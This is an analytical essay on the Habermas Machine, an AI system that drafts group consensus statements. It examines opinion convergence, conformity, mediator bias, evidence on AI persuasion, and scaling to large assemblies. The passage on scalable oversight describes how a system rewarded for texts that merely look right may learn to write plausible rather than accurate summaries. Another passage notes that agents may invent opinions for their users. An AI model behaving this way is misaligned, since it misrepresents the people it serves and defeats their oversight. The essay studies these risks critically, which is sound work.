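From these ratings they calculated group agreement, which is the share of a group on one side minus the share on the other, in percentage points. If three of our five members favour votes at 16 and two oppose them, group agreement is 60 − 40 = 20. If one of the opponents changes sides, it rises to 80 − 20 = 60. If that opponent becomes neutral instead, it rises to 60 − 20 = 40.

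The score doesn't measure how strongly people hold their views, so it stays the same when a member moves from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree". It also doesn't show which side is larger. A group that went from 4–1 in favour of votes at 16 to 4–1 against would score 60 both times.

In the three main cohorts, group agreement rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points, or about eight on average. One member of five joining the larger side is worth 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five groups, or one participant in 25. In the first cohort, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent, and the other two cohorts had similar increases. That sounds like a much bigger change, but the two results fit together. If all the newly unanimous groups had started at 4–1, they would account for most of that cohort's 8.6 points:

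(38.6 − 22.8) per cent × 40 ≈ 6.3 points

Much of the rise could therefore have come from lone dissenters joining the others. Good arguments might have persuaded them, or they might have wanted to fit in.

### What participants said about their own views

At the end of each round, participants said whether their view had changed. They reported no change in 60.3 per cent of rounds and a move closer to the group's opinion in 30.1 per cent. Yet in 66.6 per cent of rounds they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of their current view.

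In at least 27 per cent of cases, participants reported no change of view but still preferred the group statement to their own. This minimum assumes that participants chose the group statement in all of the 39.7 per cent of cases where they did not report "no change".

This isn't necessarily inconsistent. The statement drew on five people's points, so a member who opposes votes at 16 may find better reasons for that position in the statement than in their own paragraph. Others may have changed their minds slightly but not noticed, or not wanted to admit it. The first explanation probably covers most cases. If so, people often chose the statement because they liked how it put their view, and their choice is poor evidence that the view had changed.

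The groups' positions moved a little. A critic writing in Communications of the ACM asks whether the machine only helps people find compromise wording and leaves the underlying tensions alone. That may be a fair description for the participants who reported no change, but it is too strong for the groups as a whole. The critic also points out that Tessler and colleagues did not measure whether members came to understand or respect one another more, which could matter a good deal for whether an agreement lasts beyond the session.

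### Whether reading other opinions is enough

A group statement tells members something about what the others think, and this alone might bring their views closer together. To test this, Tessler and colleagues had 372 people in 75 groups rate one another's opinions without ever seeing a group statement. Group agreement did not rise. The estimated change was −0.5 points (standard error 1), and the 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −2.5 to 1.5 excludes a rise anywhere near eight points.

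The comparison is imperfect because these groups also had no critique phase. They couldn't object to a text and see a second version, so they had less reason to keep thinking about the question. In another experiment, the groups with human mediators had no critique phase either, but members' views converged to a similar extent in the rounds where the human's statement beat the machine's. Critiques therefore don't seem to be necessary for convergence.

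The result with human mediators also suggests that convergence comes from the mediation process and not from anything special about the machine. Tessler and colleagues draw this conclusion cautiously because the analysis was exploratory. Another reason for caution is that members in those rounds had also read the machine's statement, which could have influenced them even though it lost to the human's.

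People can also change their minds without a mediator. In the self-reflection experiment by Li and colleagues, the groups without AI help changed their opinions mainly during the ten-minute discussion. The comparison with reading four paragraphs shows that the machine's process did more than passive reading, but such reading is a weak substitute for a conversation. Nobody has compared that process with five people talking for the same fifteen minutes.

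### Why views moved towards the majority

Members disagreed at the start of 803 of the 1,047 rounds in the main cohorts (about 77 per cent). The initial majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, depending on the cohort, and the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent. Majorities grew more often even though the revised statements gave minority opinions slightly more than their proportional weight.

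Random changes of answer would tend to shrink majorities, so something else must explain the shift towards them. Suppose each member of a group split 4–1 has a 10 per cent chance of switching sides at random. On average, 0.4 members would leave the majority and 0.1 would join it, because the majority has more members who could switch.

The arguments in the statement could have moved participants toward the majority's side. A majority of three writes more than a minority of two and will probably think of more reasons, so a statement that represents everyone fairly will contain more arguments for the majority's side. A member who judged each argument purely on its merits might still tend to end up on that side.

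Conformity could also explain the change. Privacy removes most of the social pressure of a meeting, but the statement often reveals which side is larger, and members in the minority may conclude that they are probably wrong. That inference is sensible when the others know more, but weak when all five members wrote for five minutes without a briefing.

Tessler and colleagues tested whether people moved towards the majority because they had to judge several statements that took its side. For each group, they calculated the fraction of statements that fell on the majority's side of the median opinion. Groups that saw more such statements did not move detectably further towards the majority (coefficient 0.058, standard error 0.07). They infer that the content of the statements caused the change, rather than mere exposure to the majority's view. The test doesn't establish this, because members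 can learn which side is larger from the winning statement alone and conform to it, however many of the drafts leaned that way.

They also found that the more a participant endorsed the final statement, the more their later position reflected the others' initial views. They take this as a sign that a good statement allowed people to shift. That may be right, but people who were already moving toward the others' view would also have endorsed the statement more strongly.

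*Beyond Polarization* (2026) suggests that a more useful check is whether participants' ratings stay in the same order. If everyone moves towards the middle in the same order, the change looks like conformity or regression to the mean (the tendency of extreme answers to be less extreme the second time), whereas a change in the order looks more as if arguments changed people's minds. Suppose five members rate lowering the voting age to 16 at 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 before the session, and the ratings afterwards are 3, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The spread narrows by the same amount whoever holds each rating. But if the member who started at 2 is now at 6, and the one who started at 7 is now at 4, they probably weren't just moving towards the average.

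The check isn't decisive, because careless answers also reshuffle people, and a good argument can move everyone the same way. It would still be worth doing, and other researchers may be able to run it without recruiting anyone, because the developers have published their human feedback data.

### The virtual citizens' assembly

The virtual citizens' assembly offers another way to examine these explanations, because all its groups discussed the same questions. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits people for citizens' assemblies, chose the 200 participants to match the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They discussed three questions in each of the three sessions, covering immigration, the retirement age, the prison population, Brexit, climate change, universal childcare, the minimum wage, national pride and the value of the internet.

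Group agreement rose here too. Tessler and colleagues also found some evidence, on five of the nine questions, that groups that had no contact with each other moved in the same direction.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| We should try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Asylum policy should make it easier to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
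| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for prisons and asylum. Tessler and colleagues call the evidence for the other three marginal, and with nine questions to test, any one of those weaker results could be due to chance. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33 to 41 per cent, but the change in ratings was not statistically significant. Views on Brexit did not change, as one would expect, since by 2023 people in the UK had been hearing arguments about it for at least seven years and a few more paragraphs would contain little that was new.

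Conformity within groups does not easily explain the results on asylum and national pride. Fewer than half the participants agreed with these positions at first, so supporters would have been outnumbered in many groups unless many of the other participants were neutral. Conforming to the majority should have reduced support in those groups, but support for the two positions rose by 12 and 15 points.

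Two explanations remain for a shift that occurs in many separate groups. Some arguments may be better or less familiar than others and so persuade people in group after group, which is close to what Habermas hoped for. Alternatively, the mediator, which was the same for all the groups, may have favoured the same side each time. Four of the five shifts, all but the one on national pride, were towards positions more common on the British left. That pattern fits a left-leaning mediator fairly well, but we would also see it if those positions had the better arguments on these questions.

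The assembly had no control group that answered the same questions twice without deliberating. Participants probably didn't change their minds about prisons by 15 points within an hour for some unrelated reason, but a control group would have helped show whether deliberation caused the smaller changes, such as the five-point change on net zero.

### Whether the machine's wording moved people

Tessler and colleagues tested whether the mediator's slant affected participants' opinions. For each group and question in the assembly, they measured the fraction of statements that fell on the "agree" side of the members' median opinion. They checked whether more people moved towards agreeing in the groups whose statements leaned that way. The coefficient was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.15). In the paper's opening summary, they write that the shifts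 "were not attributable to biases in the AI".

The result doesn't justify so firm a conclusion. If both quantities are proportions, as they appear to be, the best estimate is that moving from no agree-leaning statements to only agree-leaning statements would shift an extra 11 per cent of members towards agreeing, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −3 to 25 per cent. The data are compatible with no effect, but also with an effect larger than any shift in the table above. The null result from the groups that only read opinions was far more precise.

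There are other reasons why the test could miss a real effect:

- The position scores from the embeddings are rough, and errors of this kind tend to hide a relationship.
- The test counts how many statements leaned one way, and not how far they leaned.
- If the machine leaned the same way in nearly every group, there would be little variation for the test to detect.
- A text can influence people without leaning towards either side, for example by introducing a new proposal or leaving out an awkward fact.

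How participants saw the machine may also matter. MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises an argument by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg that people may have trusted the Habermas Machine because they thought it was objective, and that this trust may rest on a misunderstanding of design choices such as the ranking method and model tuning. Participants knew that an algorithm wrote the statements, which could have made them more willing to go along with the text.

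There is some evidence against a general tendency to see AI as neutral. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, people who thought they were talking to an AI found it less neutral than people who thought they were talking to a human (d = −0.52). But within the first group, those who had more faith in machines also saw the chatbot as more neutral and changed their beliefs more. Cohen and Kugelberg's claim could therefore hold for some participants but not for the average one. This chatbot also disputed people's beliefs, which is likely to make it seem less neutral than one that summarises a group's opinions.

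A randomised experiment could largely settle whether a draft's wording changes members' opinions. For each group, researchers could take two drafts that the reward model predicts members will like equally, one leaning slightly towards each side, and show the group one of them at random. If members' positions followed the draft they received, the wording must have moved them. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues recommend tracking this kind of bias as such systems are developed and used. That is sensible, but researchers should first find a better way to measure it.

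### How far AI-written text shifts opinions

Other experiments give an idea of how large the drafter's influence could be. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 people in the UK on 707 political issues. Conversations with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further on a 100-point scale than a single 200-word message from the same model did, which made them 41 per cent more persuasive. The message alone must therefore have moved people by about 7 points:

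2.94 / 0.41 ≈ 7.2

The Habermas Machine's statements are a little shorter than that, and nobody tells it to persuade. A statement that has to please all five members will also be less forceful than a message written for one side. So 7 points is probably too high an estimate for a group statement, but it shows that a couple of paragraphs can have an effect.

Text can change people's opinions without being openly persuasive. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), people who saw AI-generated search summaries on four debated topics moved towards the position each summary favoured, compared with people who saw no summary. Their support for related policies also moved. The researchers deliberately made the summaries stress either benefits or harms, so the study tested the effect of slanted summaries, not how often summaries are slanted.

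*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) is mostly reassuring about political bias in AI summaries, but on some topics, summaries of politically neutral articles leaned left more often than right. Among neutral articles about gender and diversity, 14 per cent got left-leaning summaries and 3 per cent got right-leaning ones. For abortion, the figures were 10 and 4 per cent. An AI mediator might likewise be fair on most questions but biased on a few, and a test that pools nine questions could easily miss this.

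In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people in groups of three to divide a total of $7,200 in real money among charities. In each round, group members discussed three charities in a live text chat for five minutes, usually with an AI facilitator, and then each proposed a division. The facilitators did not significantly increase consensus, but they shifted the amounts for some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a facilitator can influence what a group decides without changing how much its members agree.

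Participants still preferred having a facilitator. The main reason they gave was that it made the discussion more inclusive, although neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed more equal participation. They also trusted the process more in the conditions where facilitators influenced the result. Participants' satisfaction is therefore a poor way to check whether a facilitator has steered them.

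Steering people towards what they would think if they were better informed might not be bad. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tested whether chatbots do this in *DeliberationBench*. They asked 4,088 Americans to talk with one of six language models about either policy proposals or travel. The models were not instructed to persuade. The 65 proposals came from four earlier deliberative polls. On average, the opinions of people who discussed the proposals moved in directions that correlated with the changes in those polls, while the opinions of people who talked about travel did not.

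This makes the charitable reading of the virtual citizens' assembly more plausible. A language model can raise considerations that convince people and would also have convinced them at a deliberative weekend. But Hewitt and colleagues warn that opinions can shift in the same direction through different mechanisms, and one of their results supports this. The deliberative polls brought Republicans and Democrats closer together by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, while the chatbots left the gap almost unchanged (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear more than political opponents would, but they did not test this. The Habermas Machine did bring people's views closer together, perhaps because everyone in a group had to judge the same text.

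The six models influenced participants in very similar ways, even though participants enjoyed some much more than others. If the same is true of AI mediators, using one company's model to check another's for slant may not reveal much, since both could lean the same way.

### Selecting drafts and selecting for persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and their co-authors also tested a method much like the Habermas Machine's simulated election. At each turn of a conversation, the language model generated at least 12 replies, and a reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive. The method raised the effect of an 8-billion-parameter model from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or beat a much larger commercial model. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, possibly because their replies varied less and left the reward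 model less to choose from.

The Habermas Machine's reward model predicts approval rather than a change of mind, so it should usually favour texts close to what members already think. But participants ranked the training statements after reading them. Someone who opposes lowering the voting age to 16 might read a draft in favour, find it half convincing and rank it second instead of last. The training data would record only that a person with this opinion liked that draft. The model may therefore learn to favour drafts that persuade such people, although nobody intended it to.

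It is unknown whether drafts gain approval by changing members' positions to any significant extent. Researchers could find out by asking members for their position again after they read each draft, and checking whether the drafts with the highest predicted approval also change positions the most. If they do, the drafts produced some of the high endorsement, and not all of it reflects agreement that already existed.

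In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. If a false claim gets into a group statement, members' votes are therefore unlikely to remove it.

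An easy precaution would be to tell members what the system is designed to do. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people a chatbot was meant to persuade them, and showing them its exact instructions, made it less persuasive on all 60 UK issues tested, by an estimated 2 points or more. But according to Hackenburg, Wagner and their co-authors, merely labelling a message as AI-written has not been found to make it less persuasive. Habermas Machine participants knew that an algorithm wrote the statements. Organisers could also explain that it selects texts that members are predicted to approve of, and that reading them may change members' minds.

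### How long the changes last

There is no later survey of the Habermas Machine's participants, so the persuasion experiments give the best available indication of how long the changes last. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate persuasive effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, 2,782 people rated their attitudes again 5 to 10 months after talking to an AI or a human persuader.

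| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (not distinguishable from zero) |

If the 15-point rise in support for reducing the prison population faded as fast as the AI's effect did, only about 2 points would remain:

15 × (1.9 / 12.9) ≈ 2.2

The comparison with a conversation in which a stranger tries to persuade someone is only illustrative. Participants may remember an agreement they helped write better than such a conversation, or they may forget it sooner, since they spent only about 15 minutes on each question and nobody had an interest in making them remember it.

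A follow-up would also help explain why people changed their minds. As Hackenburg, Wagner and their co-authors note, earlier research suggests that attitude changes last longer when people have evaluated the arguments thoroughly. If members who adopted the majority's view had returned to their earlier opinions within a few months, conformity or a passing impression of the text would become a more likely explanation than good reasons. Lasting change would be encouraging, but it wouldn't prove that the reasons were good, because people can hold mistaken views for years.

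What people say on a survey may not predict what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that talking to an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, but that its effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. For instance, instructing the AI to provide information changed attitudes more than other approaches did, but did not change behaviour any more than they did. A member who moves from 3 to 5 on the voting age might therefore still vote the same way in a referendum on it.

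This matters most when someone acts on a statement soon after the session. A council that adopted a statement within a week would be relying on participants' opinions when they had shifted the most, and its policy could still be in force after most of that shift had faded.

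## Larger groups and public decisions

A council that wanted a statement from its residents would need to hear from far more than five people. The Habermas Machine's developers tested it only in small groups, and even in the virtual citizens' assembly they divided the 200 participants into groups that each produced their own statements. Tessler and colleagues expect the system to handle many more people, partly because the amount of text that leading language models can take in at once grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025.

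Volume is probably the smaller problem. At 65 words each, 1,000 opinions come to 65,000 words, which current models can read in one go. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) objects that training a personalised reward model for every participant would take too much computing. That seems to misdescribe the 2024 system, which uses one reward model for everybody. Scoring 16 drafts for 1,000 people would take 16,000 scores instead of 80, which is feasible. The same paper also asks how output quality changes as more opinions go in, which is much harder to answer.

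### Why a bigger group may get an emptier statement

Tessler and colleagues (2026) warn that optimising for endorsement in larger groups might produce short, bland statements with little substance. Outside readers found the small groups' statements informative, but statements from larger and more varied groups may not be.

Size alone makes no difference to the Schulze method, since 600 people against 400 give the same winner as three against two. But small groups are often lopsided by chance. Suppose 40 per cent of the public firmly support votes at 16, 40 per cent firmly oppose them, and 20 per cent prefer a bland text saying that any change needs care. Everyone with a firm view ranks the bland text second. In a random group of five, the chance that at least three members are firmly on the same side is

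2 × [10(0.4)³(0.6)² + 5(0.4)⁴(0.6) + (0.4)⁵] ≈ 63 per cent

and in those groups that side's text wins. In a random group of 1,000, neither side will have a majority, so the bland text will win practically every time. Researchers who tested only groups of five would conclude that the system usually takes a position.

A long statement could avoid some of this by giving each view its own passage. But if statements stay at about 126 words, a group of 1,000 gets roughly one word for every eight people, and the model has to leave some views out. Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, review evidence that language models tend to keep the points that many people make and miss rare but important ones. They also cite researchers who used models to summarise public comments to a US government agency and found subtle but significant changes of meaning. Much of this evidence comes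 from models that are several years old, and current ones probably make fewer outright mistakes. It is less clear that they are better at keeping a point made by only one resident in 1,000, even when it identifies a serious flaw in a proposal.

### Checking the text against the opinions

Any member can check a statement based on five opinions in a couple of minutes. Reading 1,000 opinions would take over four hours at 250 words a minute, and few people could then judge whether a 126-word statement summed them up fairly. The statement might even include an opinion that nobody gave. Tessler and colleagues treat this as a case of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising an AI system on tasks too large or difficult for people to check directly. If organisers reward a system for texts that look right to people who can't check them, it may learn to write plausible texts instead of accurate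 ones.

One remedy is to have other models look for faults. Tessler and colleagues cite an experiment in which model-written critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* describes a small model that takes about 0.03 seconds to judge how well a summary represents one opinion, while most general-purpose models took more than eight. At those speeds, checking a summary against 1,000 opinions would take the small model half a minute and most of the others more than two hours. The small model's scores correlated only moderately with people's own, though, so it could help find problems but couldn't certify that a text was fair.

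*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes a more thorough check. The system would link each clause of a statement to the contributions it most resembles, then remove those contributions and write the text again to see what changes. It would flag any cluster of similar opinions that no clause came close to. Participants could also challenge clauses that misrepresented them. The suggested allowance for people in underrepresented clusters is

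3 + 2 × (1 − the cluster's share of participants)

challenges per round, and three for everyone else. Someone in a cluster of 10 per cent would get 4.8. This is still only a blueprint, and a group of 1,000 could submit at least 3,000 challenges in a round, which somebody would have to judge.

Asking a random sample would take less work. If organisers asked 100 of the 1,000 participants whether the statement represented their view, they could estimate the share of all participants who would say yes to within about ten percentage points. But they could miss a small minority. If 20 participants hold a view, there is about a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰) that the sample includes none of them.

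### Merging statements in stages

Tessler and colleagues' preferred remedy is to divide the task. They imagine 1,000 residents discussing a local issue at 100 virtual tables of ten:

1. The Habermas Machine finds a statement for each table.
2. It groups the tables into ten clusters of ten and looks for agreement among the tables in each cluster.
3. It looks for agreement among the ten clusters.

This makes 111 statements, and each combines only ten texts. Ten table statements of 126 words each take about five minutes to read, so residents could check any stage. A 2021 experiment set a precedent by using a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole books in parts, because the model could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. Tessler and colleagues have not tested the proposal with people, and they do not specify who would rank the drafts after the first stage.

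The danger is that a minority spread thinly across the tables will vanish. Suppose residents sit at random, and a point gets into a statement only if at least three of the ten people or texts being merged contain it. The binomial formula then gives these results:

| Share of residents who make the point | Tables that mention it | Clusters that mention it | Chance that the final statement mentions it |
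|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 7% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 20 per cent | 32% | 67% | 99.7% |

A point almost certainly drops out of the final statement if 100 randomly seated residents make it, and almost certainly survives if 200 do. But 27 residents would be enough if three of them sat at each of three tables in each of three clusters.

The threshold of three is invented, and the real machine may represent minority views better. In the 2024 experiments, minority opinions had roughly proportional weight in the first statements. If that held at every stage, the views of a tenth of the residents would get about 13 of the 126 words. But those weights don't show whether a particular argument or proposal would be kept, and a model that tends to drop rare points would have three chances to do so.

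Physicists have studied a similar effect in staged voting. In the models that *Sociophysics* (2008) reviews, random groups each elect a representative by majority, the representatives form new groups, and so on to the top. *Stability of leadership in bottom-up hierarchical organizations* finds that support for an opposition below a critical size falls to zero within a few levels. The critical size can be more than half when ties favour whoever is already in charge. According to *The drastic outcomes from voting alliances in three-party bottom-up democratic voting* (2013), with groups of four and such a tie rule, 45 per cent support falls to 24, 5 and 0 per cent at successive levels, and even 70 per cent support disappears after six levels.

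A merged text can at least mention both sides, so these models of choosing between two sides apply more directly if each table has to adopt a position. If 55 per cent of the 1,000 residents want a change, and a tie at any table or cluster means keeping things as they are, the same arithmetic gives the change only about a 15 per cent chance of winning at the end.

Organisers could reduce these risks by passing up each table's unresolved objections with its statement. They could also let all 1,000 residents vote on the final drafts, because ranking four statements takes each person no longer in a large group than in a small one. The vote would prevent 27 people from imposing a point that most residents opposed, but it wouldn't restore a point that had been dropped earlier.

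### What other systems return

Systems for larger groups differ in what they give back, and some avoid the merging problem by not producing a single statement.

| System | What people contribute | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | An opinion, rankings and a critique | One group statement |
| Polis | Short statements and votes on other people's | A map of groups with similar votes |
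| Collective dialogue | Answers, votes and reasons | A set of proposed policies |
| Supernotes | Notes about a social media post | One combined note |
| Habermolt | Their views, through a personal AI agent | One group statement, open to revision |

On Polis, participants write short statements and vote on one another's, and software then groups people who voted alike. Since no model writes the statements, none can add an idea that no participant had. A minority that votes together can also appear in the results as its own group, whereas a single consensus statement might leave out its view. But Polis doesn't process the reasoning behind the votes, as Tessler and colleagues point out, and participants don't get a compromise text to consider. Lazar and Manuali describe a project called Recursive Public, in which participants used Polis to set an agenda for AI policy and language models then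 summarised and clustered their arguments. The project produced a list of priorities and a set of guidelines on one of those priorities.

A collective dialogue combines voting with drafting. In a 2023 project that Lazar and Manuali describe, participants read a discussion guide, answered questions on the platform Remesh and voted on some of one another's answers. The software predicted how they would have voted on the rest. A language model then summarised the answers that drew least disagreement and turned them into policies. The organisers chose among these, experts refined them, participants gave reasons for and against, and the public voted on each policy and on the whole set. Involving people at several stages after the model's draft makes mistakes easier to catch, but it also gives the organisers and experts a good deal of influence.

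Supernotes use a language model to combine several users' notes into one for Community Notes, the system on X in which users add context or corrections to posts. Tessler and colleagues call the early evidence promising and consider the tool similar in spirit to the Habermas Machine. A note is easier to check than a consensus statement, however, because it usually contains factual claims that readers can look up, while no source can show whether a statement on the voting age is the right compromise.

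### Taiwan's online assembly

The best-known public use is an online assembly about AI and false information that Taiwan held on 23 March 2024. In a speech archived on SayIt, Audrey Tang, then digital minister, recalls that language models combined the ideas from 45 rooms, experts answered questions about them, and people voted. More than 85 per cent agreed that the proposals were very good ideas, and Tang says the rest could live with them.

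The official record describes something closer to an ordinary deliberative poll. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reports in *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* that 447 people met in 44 groups. They had the usual briefing, experts, and before-and-after surveys, and the organisers prepared the policy options. Participedia's *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (2024) likewise lists an opinion survey as the decision method. Language models may well have helped combine the groups' ideas, but neither record includes a vote on an AI-written text, so the assembly is weak evidence that large groups will endorse one.

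Tang's figure probably comes from the survey questions about regulation. Participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10, and the ministry counted 6 or more as agreement.

| Proposal | Agreed afterwards | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Large platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 85.3% | −3.2 |
| The government should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 86.2% | −1.0 |
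| Platforms should pay substantial fines for harmful misuse of AI | 85.5% | −4.4 |
| AI systems that break the standards should be suspended until corrected | 83.5% | −6.9 |
| Platforms should have to disclose their algorithms | 55.6% | −27.5 |

The first two proposals conflict, at least if read literally, yet at least 71 per cent of participants must have agreed with both. They probably meant that platforms and the government should each do a lot. So proposals can each get over 85 per cent approval without settling the main question of who should be in charge. The figures also don't show that the remaining 15 per cent would tolerate the proposals, because that group includes opponents as well as people who were neutral.

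Support for disclosing algorithms fell from 83 to 56 per cent in an afternoon, a drop almost as large as those on lobbying in London and refugees in Dallas.

Tang has also described the participants as statistically the same as the wider population. The organisers matched them on age, gender and region, but 88 per cent had at least a college education, and the organisers had deliberately recruited people who worked in the digital industry. They sent 200,000 text messages and got 1,760 valid responses, less than 1 per cent.

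According to Tang, people in the rooms had to convince the nine others at their table before an idea could move up. This is a sensible way to filter out weak proposals, but it is much stricter than the threshold of three in the calculation above. An idea with one supporter in every room could have 45 supporters and still not move up.

The assembly didn't make law, but Tang showed the result to the three parties in parliament, and the ministry linked it to a draft anti-fraud law that would require online advertisements to disclose deepfakes of people. It is hard to say how much the assembly influenced the draft, because participants had approved of nearly everything, including labelling AI-generated content.

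### Habermolt and AI representatives

Habermolt, in public use in 2026, hands more of the work to machines. People's AI agents write the opinions, propose the statements and rank them. By May 2026, Low and colleagues had counted 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions. That averages about 17 opinions per deliberation, too few to show how the process would work with a thousand. The statements had no official force.

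Users can tell their agent what they think about a topic, or let it join deliberations on its own and speak from what it remembers about them. When somebody adds a new statement, the platform places it in the middle of every existing agent's ranking until the agents reconsider, so some of the votes behind a winning statement may be placeholders. A weekly email asks users to review the action that seems most likely to have misrepresented them, but users make few revisions, so probably few of them check.

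Low and colleagues compared the platform's winning statements with plain summaries on ten deliberations. Two language models judged them from the agents' point of view. Among clear verdicts, one model chose the winning statements 62 per cent of the time and the other 93 per cent. That is encouraging about the voting procedure, but no user judged the statements. Giving the agents more information about their users may not help much, since longer profiles did not make the agents' opinions more distinctive.

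Agents also speak when people would have stayed silent. In the human groups that Shao studied, about a fifth of participants never posted in the discussion, while the agents standing in for them almost always did. This could help people who are too busy or shy to speak. But some people are silent because they have no opinion, and an agent might invent one for them.

### Whether people would take part

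An assembly can represent the public only if a wide range of people are willing to join. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) summarises an experiment in which 1,850 people in Germany read descriptions of deliberative tasks, some facilitated by AI and some by humans. People were less willing to take part when AI was the facilitator, and they expected the discussion to be worse. The effect was larger among people sceptical of AI.

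People who have tried such systems are more positive about them. Tessler and colleagues report that participants in the 2024 experiments usually felt they had influenced the outcome, often said they liked the process, and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. They also cite a study in which people rated discussions with Stanford's automated moderator about as highly as those with human moderators. These results are compatible with the German findings, because the German participants judged only descriptions, as Sharoff notes, while the others had already agreed to take part.

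A good experience might win over some sceptics, but only if they attend. If they stay away, the statement will represent people who trust AI, which would be a serious bias in an assembly about regulating it. Organisers could measure this bias by sending real invitations that differ only in whether they mention an AI or a human mediator, then comparing who turns up.

### Binding and advisory use

Lazar and Manuali argue that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions. Their main concern is whether the losing side can accept the result. After a majority vote, the losers can see how everyone's votes produced the result. If a model turns opinions into a decision, they can't inspect how it did so, and running it again may produce a different text. They also can't rule out that the model was biased or that someone manipulated it, and people would have more reason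 to try to manipulate it if the stakes were high.

They also doubt that politics is short of proposals. A statement may win approval in an experiment because it is vague, or because participants had nothing to lose, and neither advantage would last long in a real dispute. Letting agents vote for people would also deprive citizens of the chance to change their minds by dealing directly with opponents. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, agree that models should not be closely involved in formal decisions, but they are more hopeful about using them to summarise opinions, find agreement and help people express themselves.

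Tessler and colleagues reply that the Habermas Machine's statements are proposals, which people can criticise, change, accept or reject, and aren't meant to be binding policies. This answers much of the objection. Once the four final drafts are written, the members' rankings determine the winner by the Schulze method, and anyone can repeat the count.

Voting on the four drafts doesn't address how they were selected, since members can't choose a text that the predicted votes have already eliminated. The drafter's instructions may also settle questions that seem to be left to the vote. In a prompt used for training, Gudiño-Rosero instructed the model to summarise everyone's opinions and also respect the majority's decision. That may be a reasonable rule, but participants should know about it before they vote. They should also be able to reject all the drafts or add one of their own. Otherwise,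 their approval may only mean that the other drafts were worse.

The reply also works only if people vote on the text. Officials who use a model to summarise 10,000 responses to a consultation normally don't ask the respondents to approve the summary, although it may shape the policy. Lazar and Manuali would hold such summaries to a higher standard than human ones, because nobody can hold a model accountable and one model's bias can affect many consultations.

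Keeping everything advisory has a drawback too. In Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026), Beth Simone Noveck warns that consultation without a clear connection to decisions breeds cynicism. A council could address both concerns by promising to debate the residents' statement and answer it publicly by a fixed date, while leaving the decision to a recorded vote of its elected members. Residents would then know what effect their statement had, and which members to vote out if they disagreed with the outcome.

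## What participants accept when they endorse a statement

A council that receives an endorsed statement still has to work out what people meant by endorsing it. Suppose all five members of the voting-age group mark "agree" on this final statement: "Sixteen-year-olds should be able to vote in local elections as a trial, but the age for general elections should stay at 18 for now." They could mean at least four different things.

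| What "agree" expresses | What the member thinks | What would end the endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the content | The trial is the right policy | Good evidence that it isn't |
| Acceptance for the purposes of discussion | I have doubts, but let's take the trial as given and discuss the details | The end of the discussion |
| Acceptance of a fair procedure | I would keep the age at 18 everywhere, but we all had a say and this text won | Learning that the procedure was unfair |
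| Willingness to live with a compromise | I want votes at 16 in every election, but this is the best I can get | A chance of getting more |

A member may endorse a statement because they trust the procedure, in which case they would have accepted whichever draft won. They may instead be accepting a compromise after comparing the draft with the likely alternatives, and may think the procedure was poor.

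### What the experiments asked

The idea of accepting something for the purposes of discussion comes from the philosopher of language Robert Stalnaker. In his account, a proposition belongs to the common ground of a conversation if everyone accepts it for that conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on. Nobody has to believe the proposition itself, so an opponent of votes at 16 can accept the trial for an hour while the group discusses which councils should run it.

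In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues use Stalnaker's idea to describe the purpose of the Habermas Machine as finding propositions that participants can accept in the conversation without necessarily holding them as deep personal beliefs. That is a sensible aim for a text that people will go on to negotiate over, but the experiments didn't measure that kind of acceptance. In 2024 the endorsement question was "do you personally agree with this statement?", which most people would take to be about belief. Members also saw only which statement had won, not how the others had rated it. They could guess that the others accepted it, but a guess isn't enough to meet Stalnaker's definition.

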